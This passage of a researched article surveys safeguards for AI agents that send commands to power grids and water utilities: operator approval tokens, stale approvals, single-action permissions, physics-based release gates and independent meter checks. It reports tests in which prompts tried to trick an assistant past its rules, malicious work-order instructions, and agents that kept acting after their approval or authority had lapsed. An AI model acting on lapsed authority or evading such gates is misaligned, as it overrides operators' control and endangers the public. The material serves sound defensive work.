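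These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the system, and from a cloud network rather than a power grid or a water main. "Unauthorised" also has a narrow meaning here. It excludes a playbook that ran with full permission and caused an outage, and a write that escaped both the rules and the log. A wrong refusal can also do more harm on a power grid, where an operator may have only minutes to relieve an overloaded line, whereas a cloud engineer can often try again later.

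### Approval in a grid control room

For some writes, a person should decide each time. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a way to enforce this with an LLM assistant for operators of a transmission grid. The assistant worked on a network twin of the Greek grid with 46 lines. The LLM could only choose tools and fill in their inputs, and a software layer outside the model enforced four rules:

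1. Only tools on an approved list can run.
2. The assistant must stop after a set number of steps, normally five.
3. An action with side effects runs only after an operator approves it.
4. Every number in an answer comes from the grid software's results, not from the LLM's own text.

When the LLM proposes an action with side effects, the layer suspends it and asks the operator to approve it. The layer creates a single-use approval token that is valid only for that user, session, tool and exact inputs. The token expires after five minutes by default. The operator has to confirm in a separate prompt, so nobody can approve an action by claiming in the chat that a supervisor has already agreed to it.

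The researchers ran 118 tasks three times with each of four models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Some of the tasks were designed to trick the assistant into breaking the rules. All four rules held in every run, and enforcing them took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with almost two seconds for the LLM.

They then removed the layer and repeated the tasks with one of the models. It carried out the action without authorisation in all 45 runs that required approval, and the grid software's results supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers. Switching off just the approval step also let all 45 actions through. Because only the layer handled approvals, this shows that nothing else in the system would have stopped the action, not that the model would defy an operator.

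The test software approved the proposals, with no human operator involved. The actions that needed approval were two forecasts and a simulation of line failures, not live switching. In three runs of the main test, the LLM's proposal named one power line when the task asked for two. The approval rule still held, because the layer checks whether a proposal has been approved, not whether it is correct. A real operator would have had to notice the missing line. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study whether operators catch the assistant's mistakes.

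### What a human approver adds

A good operator knows things the AI doesn't, for example that a crew is repairing a main. Approval also makes a named person responsible for the decision, so that person has a reason to ask questions and investigators have someone to ask later.

The form of an approval request probably affects how carefully an operator considers it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room. The tool offers operators several plans for relieving congestion. Choosing between plans may require more thought than accepting or rejecting one, though an operator in a hurry could just take the first.

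Human approval takes time. An operator has minutes to decide about the town tank, but only seconds after a grid loses a large power station. When the response must be that fast, people have to approve the rule in advance.

Approval can also become routine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Control rooms may face the same risk if approving takes one click but refusing means filling in a form.

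Programmers already approve agents' actions in large numbers, and their experience gives reason to doubt that approval is a reliable safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed AI-written code approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The study acknowledges that some of this change may reflect justified trust in agents that had done well.

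Control-room staff may be less prone to automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the studies that gave experts realistic tasks from their own field found much weaker automation bias, or none. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers who had no stake in the outcome. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that people at the US Military Academy were less susceptible than the general public. Grid operators are trained and accountable too, but so are many programmers, which suggests that training doesn't help much once there are too many approval requests.

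*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. An operator who received 500 requests in a 12-hour shift would have 86 seconds for each, with no time for other work, and could easily miss a dangerous request among the routine ones. The paper's results come from modelling, not from tests on people, but operators would have too little time per request for a safeguard to ask them about everything.

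*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Engineers should define "high-impact" in advance, because an AI that is confident and wrong would not flag its own action as uncertain. A water utility could divide its writes like this:

| Write | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Small setpoint change within the gate's limits | An engineer, once, by setting the limits |
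| Change of mode, or a command to a pump or valve | The operator on duty, each time |
| Protection setting or controller program | Two engineers, one of whom turns the key at the station |

The utility should also watch for signs that approval has become a formality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue. An operator who approves a ten-step switching plan in two seconds has not reviewed it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A long run of approvals is therefore a poor reason to remove the approval step, and a record showing that the approved changes turned out well would be a better one.

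### When an approval no longer applies

Suppose an operator approves a pressure increase at 14:00, but the command waits in a queue until 14:05. If a crew opens the main for a repair at 14:03, the approval becomes stale because the plant has changed, though it was sound when given. The approval also becomes stale if, at 14:03, the shift supervisor withdraws the AI's permission to change the pressure, even if the plant hasn't changed.

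*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains why a common safeguard catches only some of these cases. Many systems give each resource a version number and refuse a command if the number has changed since the approval. If only the permission has changed, the version number still matches and the system accepts the command.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security flaws involving approvals, since fixed, from three AI agent products. In 12, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the user never saw. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. In one, for example, someone could rewrite a script after the user had approved it.

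Santos-Grueiro also tested whether AI agents notice when their authority changes. The agents' instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The table shows how often each model completed the task anyway. Each entry covers 36 runs, except where Anthropic's service declined some of the Fable runs.

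| Model | No notice of the change | Received a notice | Could check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The first column is partly unfair to the models, because in 22 of the 36 runs they had no way to discover the change. Their ordinary tools would have revealed it in the other 14, yet the four models with complete results each went ahead in 8 to 13 of those runs. The three strongest models almost always stopped when someone told them about the change. But only GPT-5.6 Sol consistently checked for itself, so a plant shouldn't rely on the AI to find out that its approval has lapsed.

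The remedy is to check the approval in the same indivisible step as the write, so that nothing can change between the two. The check must also find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose an engineer approves raising the pressure to 5.1 bar while both pumps are running. One pump then fails, and the engineer approves 5.1 bar again for a single pump but later withdraws that second approval. A gate that checks each condition separately could still allow the write, because the first approval is live and the second matches the current state of the pumps. It should refuse, because no live approval covers raising the pressure with one pump.

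An indivisible step is difficult when one computer stores the approvals and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact change that expires after a time τ. If each computer's clock is within ε of the true time, nobody can use the reservation later than

τ + 2ε

after its issue. With τ at 60 seconds and ε at 1 second, that is 62 seconds. A supervisor who withdraws an approval may therefore have to wait about a minute to be sure that the command can no longer run. A shorter expiry reduces the wait but causes more valid commands to lapse.

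Authority may also need to change when nobody has withdrawn anything. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, ties an agent's authority to the evidence that it works. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t)

where X_t is the current state of the system and its surroundings. Suppose engineers tested a pump controller at demands of up to 300 m³ an hour, and a heatwave pushes demand to 400. The test results are still valid, but they no longer apply, so the AI might lose its right to write and go back to giving advice.

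Each change in authority raises a counter called the authority epoch. If the AI's command received approval in epoch 41 and the counter is now at 42, the system rejects the command and the AI must request approval again. Shajari tested this in simulated stock trading. When the market entered conditions not covered by the agent's evaluation, the agent lost its permission to trade live and its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000. In a separate test, the system rejected an outdated order before it reached the simulated broker.

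The method works only if someone has recorded which conditions the evidence depends on and the system detects when those conditions change. It can also take authority away from the AI when a water utility most needs its pumps under control, such as during a heatwave, so the fallback has to be ready before the AI loses its permission.

Shajari's test stopped the order at a local checkpoint and did not involve an outside broker that might act on old information. A plant has a similar weakness because many PLCs accept a command from any device that can reach them and cannot look up an approval. The gate can therefore check the approval only just before it sends the command, which leaves a short gap in which the approval could be withdrawn. Withdrawing the approval after a breaker has opened does not close the breaker.

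### Permission for one action

Another remedy is to give the AI no lasting write permission at all. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, turn each approved request into an execution contract

C = (a, r, t)

where *a* is the permitted action, *r* the resource and *t* the time limit. For a grid, this could be "open", "breaker 12" and "before 14:05". The system then creates a temporary identity that can do only this. If the AI gets confused and tries to open breaker 13, its identity doesn't work there.

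OpenKedge also has a version of the Korean gate's check for recent human writes. An example rule blocks an agent from changing a setting for an hour after a person changes it, unless the agent has a trust score of at least 0.8. That exception would be unwise in a plant, because an AI with a good record may still not know that a crew is working on the main.

A later paper, *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), adds a final check of conditions immediately before the action. Before shutting down a server, for example, the system confirms that no traffic is still reaching it. A grid control system could likewise confirm that the neighbouring line can still carry the extra load.

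The design was tested on 10,000 simulated requests to change cloud systems. In 300 of them, the agent tried to use an approval after it had expired or for a different action or resource, and the system refused every attempt. Without the temporary identities, all 300 could have gone ahead. Ordinary standing credentials gave access to an average of 450 resources, compared with one under the new design.

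The test included only failures the researchers had planned, and no physical equipment. A temporary identity also can't correct a bad decision. If the records show an open breaker as closed, the system will still issue a precise, short-lived permission for the wrong action.

### Nights and emergencies

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that compound identity requires the person who delegates a task to have an active session, which makes it harder for agents to deal with incidents after hours. Approval tokens raise a similar problem. If the only operator at a small water utility is away from the desk for ten minutes, a five-minute token expires and nothing happens, even if the tank is running dry.

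A utility could give the AI a standing approval with narrow limits. For example, if the tank has less than 75 m³ above its low limit between 22:00 and 06:00, the AI could run the playbook that starts the second pump, at most twice. The on-call engineer would have to approve anything else. If the town draws 300 m³ an hour and the pumps have stopped, 75 m³ lasts 15 minutes, so an engineer who needs 20 minutes to log in would be too late. The utility would have to keep more water in the tank overnight or widen the standing approval.

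Software can also give some of the approvals. In He and Yu's second design, seven separate evaluators examine each request. They include policy, dependency and risk checks, a simulation, and a link to a human reviewer. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator. The average decision took 58 milliseconds, so this could work at any hour. But evaluators that share a data source are open to common-cause failure, so, as He and Yu point out, they give less protection than the same number of independent evaluators would.

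Some emergencies leave no time for the usual approvals, so break-glass access lets someone bypass them. In Microsoft's design it is the only way to reach a network device directly, and Malik and colleagues reserve it for people. AI agents in a plant should not have it either, nor should they be able to declare the emergency. Otherwise an agent that kept receiving refusals, or an attacker who controlled it, could easily get around the rules.

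He and Yu treat emergency access as a stricter kind of permission that needs fewer approvals but still covers a single target, leaves a full record and requires a review afterwards. In their tests, the median emergency identity lasted 120 seconds. That is long enough to open a breaker, but probably too short to restart a pumping station, where an operator may need to send several commands and wait for the pressure to respond after each one. The time limit should be based on how long the procedure takes, with some allowance for mistakes.

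Their emergency route also depends on online services that could fail in the same power cut as the plant. A utility therefore needs a way to operate its essential equipment without the approval system, such as a locked control panel at the station. Someone could misuse the panel, so opening it should set off an alarm in the control room, and a supervisor should review every use. If staff open it every week, the ordinary approvals are probably too slow, and the utility should fix them before bypassing them becomes routine.

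## Testing a command's physical effect before release

An approved command from an authorised sender can still overload a power grid. Suppose two parallel lines supply a town, and each can carry at most 80 MW continuously without overheating. At night the town draws 60 MW, so an operator can open one line for maintenance and the other will carry the whole load. In the evening the town draws 100 MW, and the same command overloads the remaining line by 25%. The approval layer that Mylonas and colleagues tested would let the command through at either time if an operator had approved it.

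People made this mistake long before AI. UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, published a report on one case. *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* describes how the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line so that a ship could travel down the river Ems to the sea, as it had done several times in earlier years. This time the dispatchers relied on experience, without a calculation, to judge that the grid could still survive the loss of another component.

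Half an hour later, a second line was close to its limit. The dispatchers connected two busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation, expecting to cut the line's current by about 80 amperes, but the current rose by 67 amperes and the line tripped. Other lines followed, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. Investigators later simulated the busbar connection and saw the current increase. The dispatchers might have avoided the mistake if they had run this simulation first, although they had only two minutes.

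### The release rule and the safe set

A gate can do this calculation for every command. It needs a network twin, a computed model of the current grid, to predict what the command would do. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, gives the rule for such a gate, which in slightly simplified notation is

release *a* only if valid(*a*) and f(x, *a*) ∈ S

where *a* is the proposed command, x the estimated current state of the grid, f(x, *a*) the state that the twin predicts after the command, and S the safe set. A valid command is one of a few permitted types, names equipment that exists and has numbers within the allowed range. The safe set contains every state that meets four conditions.

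| Condition | In symbols | A command that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The grid stays connected and the calculation has a solution | C(x) = 1 | Opening the only line to a town |
| Every line stays within its rating | −F_k ≤ f_k ≤ F_k | Opening one of two heavily loaded parallel lines |
| Every generator stays within its limits | p_min ≤ p_g ≤ p_max | Asking a 200 MW generator for 250 MW |
| Load shedding stays within budget | L ≤ L_max | Cutting 80% of the supply to a hospital's substation |

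Load shedding means disconnecting customers on purpose to save the rest of the grid. It has one limit for the whole grid and a stricter one for critical customers. The generator condition also covers generators that the command doesn't mention. If the AI lowers one generator's output by 50 MW, another has to produce 50 MW more, and the twin checks whether it can.

When a command fails any condition, the gate leaves the grid as it is, lists the broken limits and passes the decision to an operator or a certified controller. Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid out of the safe set if every command goes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the twin's prediction is exact. Access controls can enforce the first two assumptions, but no model of a real grid is exact.

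This safe set is also less strict than the N-1 criterion that grid operators follow, which requires that the grid can lose any single component without a cascade of failures or a large loss of supply. Opening one of the town's two lines at night meets all four conditions in the table, but the town would lose power if the other line then tripped. UCTE's definition lets operators accept such a loss if it is predictable and limited to a small area, so a utility might allow the command for a village but not for a city. To apply N-1, a gate would repeat its prediction with each remaining component removed in turn.

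### How DC power flow predicts the result

TwinGridShield makes its predictions with DC power flow. Despite the name, this is a method for alternating-current (AC) grids, and its equations just resemble those of a direct-current circuit. In an AC grid, the voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second everywhere, but some places are slightly ahead of others. Engineers measure this lead as an angle, θ. Power flows from the place that is ahead to the place that is behind, and the flow between points i and j is

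f_ij = (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij

where x_ij is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current.

The formula is an approximation. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) lists its three assumptions: lines lose no power, voltage magnitude is nominal everywhere, and angle differences are small. These assumptions make the equations linear, so a computer can solve them in one step instead of by iteration.

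Suppose the town's two lines carry 100 MW together and have reactances of 0.10 and 0.15, in units where a power of 1 means 100 MW. Both lines connect the same two points, so they have the same angle difference. At 0.06 radians, one carries 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6, or 60 MW, and the other 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4, or 40 MW. If the AI proposes opening the 60 MW line, the gate compares 100 MW with the remaining line's rating, because that line would have to carry the full load, at an angle difference of 0.15 radians.

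| Rating in the twin | True rating | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 80 MW | Refuse | Both lines stay in service |
| 110 MW | 110 MW | Release | The remaining line runs at 91% of its rating |
| 110 MW | 88 MW | Release | The remaining line is 14% over its rating |

In the last row, the gate predicts the flow correctly but compares it with the twin's rating, and the true rating is 20% lower.

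In a similar case in 2006, the relays on an overloaded line were set to trip at 3,000 amperes at E.ON Netz's end and 2,100 at its neighbour's. E.ON Netz told the investigators that its dispatchers didn't know the lower figure, while the neighbour said it had supplied the figure. E.ON Netz's limit allowed 2,550 amperes for up to an hour. A gate that checked commands against this limit could have predicted the current perfectly and still released the command that tripped the line.

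### A thousand simulated commands

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a standard model grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), five generators and 20 branches. In each trial, total demand was between 82% and 108% of its base value, with extra variation at four buses. The model grid has no binding line ratings, so Rafy set each one to 135% of the line's base flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. A command could change a generator's output, shed load, open a branch or do nothing.

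A simulated proposer picked the commands at random, and no language model took part. The proposer's preset chance of choosing an unsafe command was 84% in 500 trials that represented an attack, such as malicious instructions hidden in a work order, and 6% in 500 normal trials. It drew the unsafe commands from the eight most severe available. Rafy then ran the same 1,000 proposals through four arrangements.

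| Safeguard | Unsafe commands executed in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe commands executed in 500 normal trials | Time within which 95% of decisions finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 40 | 0.31 ms |
| Check of the command's format | 421 | 40 | 0.48 ms |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 | 0.41 ms |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 | 0.44 ms |

The format check stopped nothing because every command was well formed. The text filter looked for visible signs of manipulation in the AI's instructions. It missed disguised instructions and ones planted in retrieved documents, and it didn't catch the unsafe commands in the normal trials, which came from errors rather than manipulation. TwinGridShield refused all 461 unsafe commands and released every safe one. Of the unsafe commands, 330 would have overloaded a branch, 66 would have split the grid, and 65 would have broken a limit on load shedding.

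These perfect scores are very weak evidence of how the gate would perform on a real grid. Rafy used the same DC model, line ratings and limits to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones the gate should refuse. If the code has no bugs, the gate will refuse every command labelled unsafe, however wrong the model is and however many trials there are. As Rafy acknowledges, the zero shows that the program follows its own rule. That is worth checking, because a sign error in one line could have let hundreds of unsafe commands through. The 421 unsafe proposals reflect the proposer's settings, not how often an attack on a real language model would succeed.

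### When the twin differs from the grid

Rafy's second experiment is more informative. The gate kept its original data, but the simulated grid differed from it. In one version, the true demand at each bus varied randomly from the gate's figure, up or down, by at most a set percentage. In the other, every branch had a lower rating than the gate assumed. The table gives the unsafe-release rate, which is the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate let through.

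| Size of the error | Wrong demand figures | Overstated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Overstated ratings did more harm than errors in demand because they were all wrong in the same direction. Demand errors partly cancel out, since one bus may draw more than expected while a neighbouring bus draws less.

The 30% figure comes from a harsh test. A line rated at 135% of its base flow is rated at only 108% after a 20% cut, so even a small shift in power can overload it. In 159 of the 1,000 trials, the lower ratings made the grid unsafe before any command, and Rafy excluded those trials. A grid with more spare capacity would probably do better, but assuming that a physics check catches nearly everything would still be unwise when its ratings are uncertain.

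The gate didn't refuse any safe commands in this experiment either. Overstated ratings can't cause such refusals, because a flow within the true rating is also within the twin's higher one.

A utility can reduce unsafe releases by adding a margin, but the gate will then block some safe commands. If the gate limits every line to 20% below its listed rating, it limits the 110 MW line in the example to 88 MW and blocks a command that would put 100 MW on it. This prevents an overload if the line's true rating is 88 MW, but blocks a safe command if it is 110 MW. More accurate ratings would allow a smaller margin. For example, a rating that follows the weather could be more accurate than a fixed one, because a line cools poorly on a hot, still day.

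The twin's grid data must also be recent. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each rated at 60 MW, carry 100 MW together. Two AI agents each propose opening a different line, and the gate tests both commands against the same snapshot. Each command alone would leave two lines carrying 50 MW each, so the gate releases both, leaving the third line to carry all 100 MW. The gate should therefore process one command at a time and update the twin before testing the next. Rafy tested only single commands, each against its own snapshot.

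Updating the twin doesn't help if the new data are false. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) points out that an AI and a gate that rely on the same false data can agree on an unsafe command.

### Voltage and other effects outside the model

DC power flow assumes a normal voltage everywhere, so it can't predict an abnormal one. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how serious this gap can be. About half an hour beforehand, the grid began to oscillate. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that operators reconnected ten 400 kV lines and reduced exports to France. These measures stopped the oscillations, but they also reduced the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up.

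*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists several causes. Many renewable generators couldn't adjust to the voltage, some conventional ones gave less voltage support than the rules required, and staff had to switch some voltage-control equipment by hand. As the voltage rose quickly, generators disconnected one after another, which raised the voltage further.

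A DC check would have shown the operators' measures as an improvement, because the grid stayed connected and the lines carried less power. A full AC calculation, which includes voltage, would have predicted the voltage increase. It might still have passed the measures, because the voltage was within its permitted range immediately afterwards. To detect the danger, the gate would also have had to test what would happen if a generator then disconnected, as the N-1 criterion requires.

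The flows that the DC approximation does predict can also be inaccurate. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) simulated the loss of every branch on three test grids. Measured against full AC results, the standard DC method had substantially larger errors than an improved method that is also linear.

One solution is to use DC power flow as a quick first check and AC power flow as a slower second one. Chehade and Zhu (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, using a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini. Utilities sometimes switch off lines in extreme weather to avoid starting wildfires. After such a shutoff on a simulated 118-bus grid, the model had to suggest up to three more lines to switch off. Switching off a line can relieve an overload elsewhere because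 power then divides differently among the remaining lines.

In this design, software checks whether each plan has the right format, names available lines and stays within the limit of three. The plan then goes through the DC calculation and, optionally, the AC one. If no plan passes, the system falls back to a default such as doing nothing.

Before any special training, the model's plans failed the AC calculation in half of the scenarios, meaning the software found no working state for the grid. Chehade and Zhu then trained the model on plans from an optimiser that used only DC equations, and the failure rate fell below 10%. DC power flow therefore seems to be a good first filter, but some plans that imitated the DC optimiser's still failed the AC calculation. A small conventional neural network trained on the same examples failed least often, so a utility may not need a language model for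 this task.

### Testing recovery plans in a simulator

A power-flow check predicts a single state after the command. In a chemical reactor or a water works, the route to that state matters too, because the temperature or pressure could exceed its limit on the way. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, therefore test whole recovery plans in a simulator before anything reaches the plant. After a fault, their system works as follows:

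1. A monitor that doesn't use a language model detects the fault.
2. A language-model agent chooses a target operating state from a map of the plant's permitted states.
3. Another agent chooses the valves, pumps or setpoints to change.
4. A simulator runs the plan with the fault included.
5. Fixed rules check safety interlocks, operating limits, recovery time and how fast the equipment would have to move.
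6. If the plan fails, the agents receive the reason and try again. If no plan passes in time, a safety fallback takes over.

The researchers tested this on a simulated plant that mixes liquids from several tanks and a simulated chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small, older OpenAI models. The times are averages for a whole run.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | Time | GPT-4o-mini | Time |
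|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing: failed pump | 10/10 | 35.5 s | 10/10 | 38.6 s |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10/10 | 34.0 s | 5/10 | 33.2 s |
| Mixing: clogging | 10/10 | 33.7 s | 10/10 | 50.5 s |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10/10 | 30.7 s | 6/10 | 42.4 s |
| Mixing: leak | 10/10 | 32.2 s | 10/10 | 45.0 s |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8/10 | 50.5 s | 9/10 | 42.7 s |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10/10 | 51.1 s | 10/10 | 36.8 s |
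| Reactor: cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10/10 | 54.0 s | 4/10 | 50.5 s |

GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 of these mixing runs and 28 of the 30 reactor runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of the mixing runs and 23 of the reactor runs. The study's totals for the mixing plant are 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, which include ten runs per model that don't appear in its breakdown by fault.

The checks can reject a bad plan, but the model still has to use the simulator's feedback to find a good one. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run to find safe setpoints. GPT-4o-mini also received corrections, but none of its runs that needed one recovered. In the mixing plant, GPT-4o-mini never left out a device that the plan needed, but it often switched on extra ones, including the weakened pump.

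One of the successful plans for the reactor ran it in a degraded mode. Deposits on the cooling surface had reduced how much heat it could remove, and the temperature kept rising even at maximum cooling. The agent reduced the flow of ingredients, so the reaction produced less heat and the reactor could keep running at a lower output.

In the reactor tests, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the fallback took over, even when the reactor kept working. This is a fair way to judge the AI, but the success rates don't show how often service continued, which a utility would also want to know.

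The results also depend on the simulator. It can test a plan only against faults that someone has already modelled, and the experiments didn't include a plant that behaves differently from its model. Rafy's second experiment suggests that such differences could matter a great deal.

The time limit for the search has to leave enough time for the fallback. In the earlier example, the town tank had 30 minutes of water, and a restart from the control room took 13 minutes, including detection. The AI could therefore search for up to 17 minutes, far longer than any average time in the table.

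A search like this is too slow for a power grid that reaches its frequency limit in 8 seconds. For systems that must react very quickly, Vyas and colleagues suggest preparing the response in advance. A grid operator could have an AI draw up plans overnight for the loss of each large power station and test them with full AC calculations. When a station fails, the gate would only need to test the plan for that station against the grid's current state. TwinGridShield's DC check typically took 0.18 milliseconds on a 14-bus grid, though a national grid has thousands of buses.

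## Checking commands against independent measurements

Rafy's gate caught every unsafe command only while its information about the grid was accurate. If that information is wrong and the AI plans from it too, the twin's prediction will match the AI's and the gate will release the command. In a November 2026 study, Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure and tests a way to prevent it.

The study is about solar panels, which raise the voltage on local power lines. The limit is 1.05 times the normal voltage, and on a sunny day the grid operator may cap the panels' output to stay below it. Suppose an AI proposes lifting the cap for one group of panels. The operator's software estimates the present voltage at 1.035 times normal and the twin predicts a rise of 0.010, so the AI and the gate both expect 1.045. If the present voltage is actually 1.046, the command will raise it to 1.056, above the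 limit.

Repeating the calculation wouldn't help, and neither would a second gate that used the same estimate. This is a common-cause failure in the data, so it can defeat a gate whose software is completely separate from the AI.

### False readings and wrong records

Sometimes the readings themselves are false. Local grids have few instruments of their own, so operators fill the gaps with demand forecasts and with data that solar equipment sends through its vendors' cloud services. An attacker who breaks into such a service can falsify the data. Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the solar equipment and cloud platforms of three major vendors. Operators run bad-data tests, which look for measurements that are inconsistent with each other, but with so few measurements they may have nothing to compare a false one against.

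In other cases every reading is correct but the records are wrong. Most local grids carry power on three conductors, called phases, and a house or small solar unit usually connects to only one of them. If the records list a solar unit on phase A when it is on phase B, the twin will predict a voltage rise on the wrong conductor.

Such errors are common. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) reports that up to 10% of phase labels are wrong or unknown in some grids. In *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2025) worked with the Texas utility Oncor on three local networks with more than 8,000 meters, where the utility's records of connections and phases were about 80% accurate. Crews change connections in a hurry after storms, and staff enter locations by hand. Some records linked customers to transformers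 miles away or across a river. Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of the connection records to over 95% by combining addresses with voltage patterns, because voltages at homes on the same transformer tend to rise and fall together.

A gate has to handle a false voltage reading differently from a digital twin that predicts the wrong response. A true reading of the present voltage can replace the false one, but it can't correct the twin.

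### Using the meter reading directly

Xia's remedy is to repeat the safety calculation with a voltage reading from a separate source. The gate approves the command only if

y + Δv ≤ V_max + τ

where y is the independent reading, Δv the rise that the twin predicts, V_max the limit and τ a tolerance for meter error. The readings come from customers' smart meters, which don't depend on the solar vendors' cloud services. With τ at zero, the example gives

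| Source of the present voltage | Voltage now | Predicted rise | Voltage afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's estimate | 1.035 | 0.010 | 1.045 | Approve |
| Independent meter | 1.046 | 0.010 | 1.056 | Refuse |

Comparing the meter with the estimate and raising an alarm when they disagree works for a gap of 0.011, but a smaller gap can fall within the meter's own error. If the estimate is 1.039 and the meter reads 1.042, the gap of 0.003 is about the size of an ordinary meter error in Xia's study. The meter reading plus the rise is still 1.052, so the gate should refuse. In Xia's tests with falsified data, a gate that only compared the two values approved 58% of unsafe requests, while one that used the reading directly approved 3%.

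Feeding the meter readings into the operator's estimate is also much weaker, because the estimate still uses the false data. Four readings typically moved the estimate only 16% of the way back to the true value. In the example, that would raise the estimate from 1.035 to about 1.037, and the gate would still approve the command.

The direct test can approve a command that takes the voltage too high, but engineers can calculate by how much. If the meter reads 0.003 too low and the true rise is 0.001 larger than predicted, an approved command could take the voltage to 1.054. However wrong the estimate is, the result at that meter can't be worse than these two errors allow. The test sets no such bound for places without a meter, so it matters which meters the gate reads.

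### Choosing the meters

An obvious choice is to read the meters where the estimate predicts the highest voltage. But a false estimate can make the most dangerous place look safe. Suppose the gate can read one of these two meters:

| Place | Estimated voltage now | Predicted rise | Estimated voltage afterwards | True voltage now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the panels | 1.035 | 0.010 | 1.045 | 1.046 |
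| Farther away | 1.044 | 0.003 | 1.047 | 1.044 |

The meter with the highest estimated voltage is farther from the panels, and its voltage would stay within the limit, so a gate that checked only that meter would approve the command. The gate would find the problem near the panels if it read the meter where the command is predicted to raise the voltage most. In Xia's tests with falsified data, the gate approved 15% of unsafe requests when it chose meters by estimated voltage and about 3% when it chose them by predicted rise.

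Adding meters catches more unsafe commands, but each one is another chance for a measurement error to block a safe command. With one meter, Xia's full gate approved 19% of unsafe requests under attack. Sixteen meters reduced this to 0.2%, but the share of safe requests refused rose from 11% to 37%. More accurate meters avoid some of this trade-off. When Xia reduced the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, the direct test approved fewer unsafe requests and refused fewer safe ones.

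### Trying part of the change first

Where the records may be wrong, the gate can apply part of the change first and compare the response with the prediction. Suppose the meter reads 1.036 and the twin predicts a rise of 0.010. The predicted voltage of 1.046 passes the test, but a phase label is wrong and the full change would actually raise the voltage by 0.020, to 1.056. The gate first lifts the cap halfway, for which the twin predicts a rise of 0.005. The voltage instead rises by 0.010 to 1.046, which is still within the limit, and the gate can refuse the rest of the change because the response didn't match the prediction.

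If a meter always reads high or low by the same small amount, the error cancels out when the gate subtracts one reading from the other. Random variation remains, so very small trials are unreliable. With a quarter of the change, the gap between the predicted and actual rise would be only 0.0025, which might be indistinguishable from noise. Xia's gate tries half the change if there is room for the true response to be 1.5 times the predicted one, and a quarter if there isn't.

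The trial is also a write, so it has to stay within the limit. In Xia's tests, trials never broke the limit when the records and readings were sound, but they broke it in 0.1% of the cases with wrong phase labels. The method suits anything that can change gradually, such as a solar cap or water pressure, but not a command to a circuit breaker.

### Results on a simulated feeder

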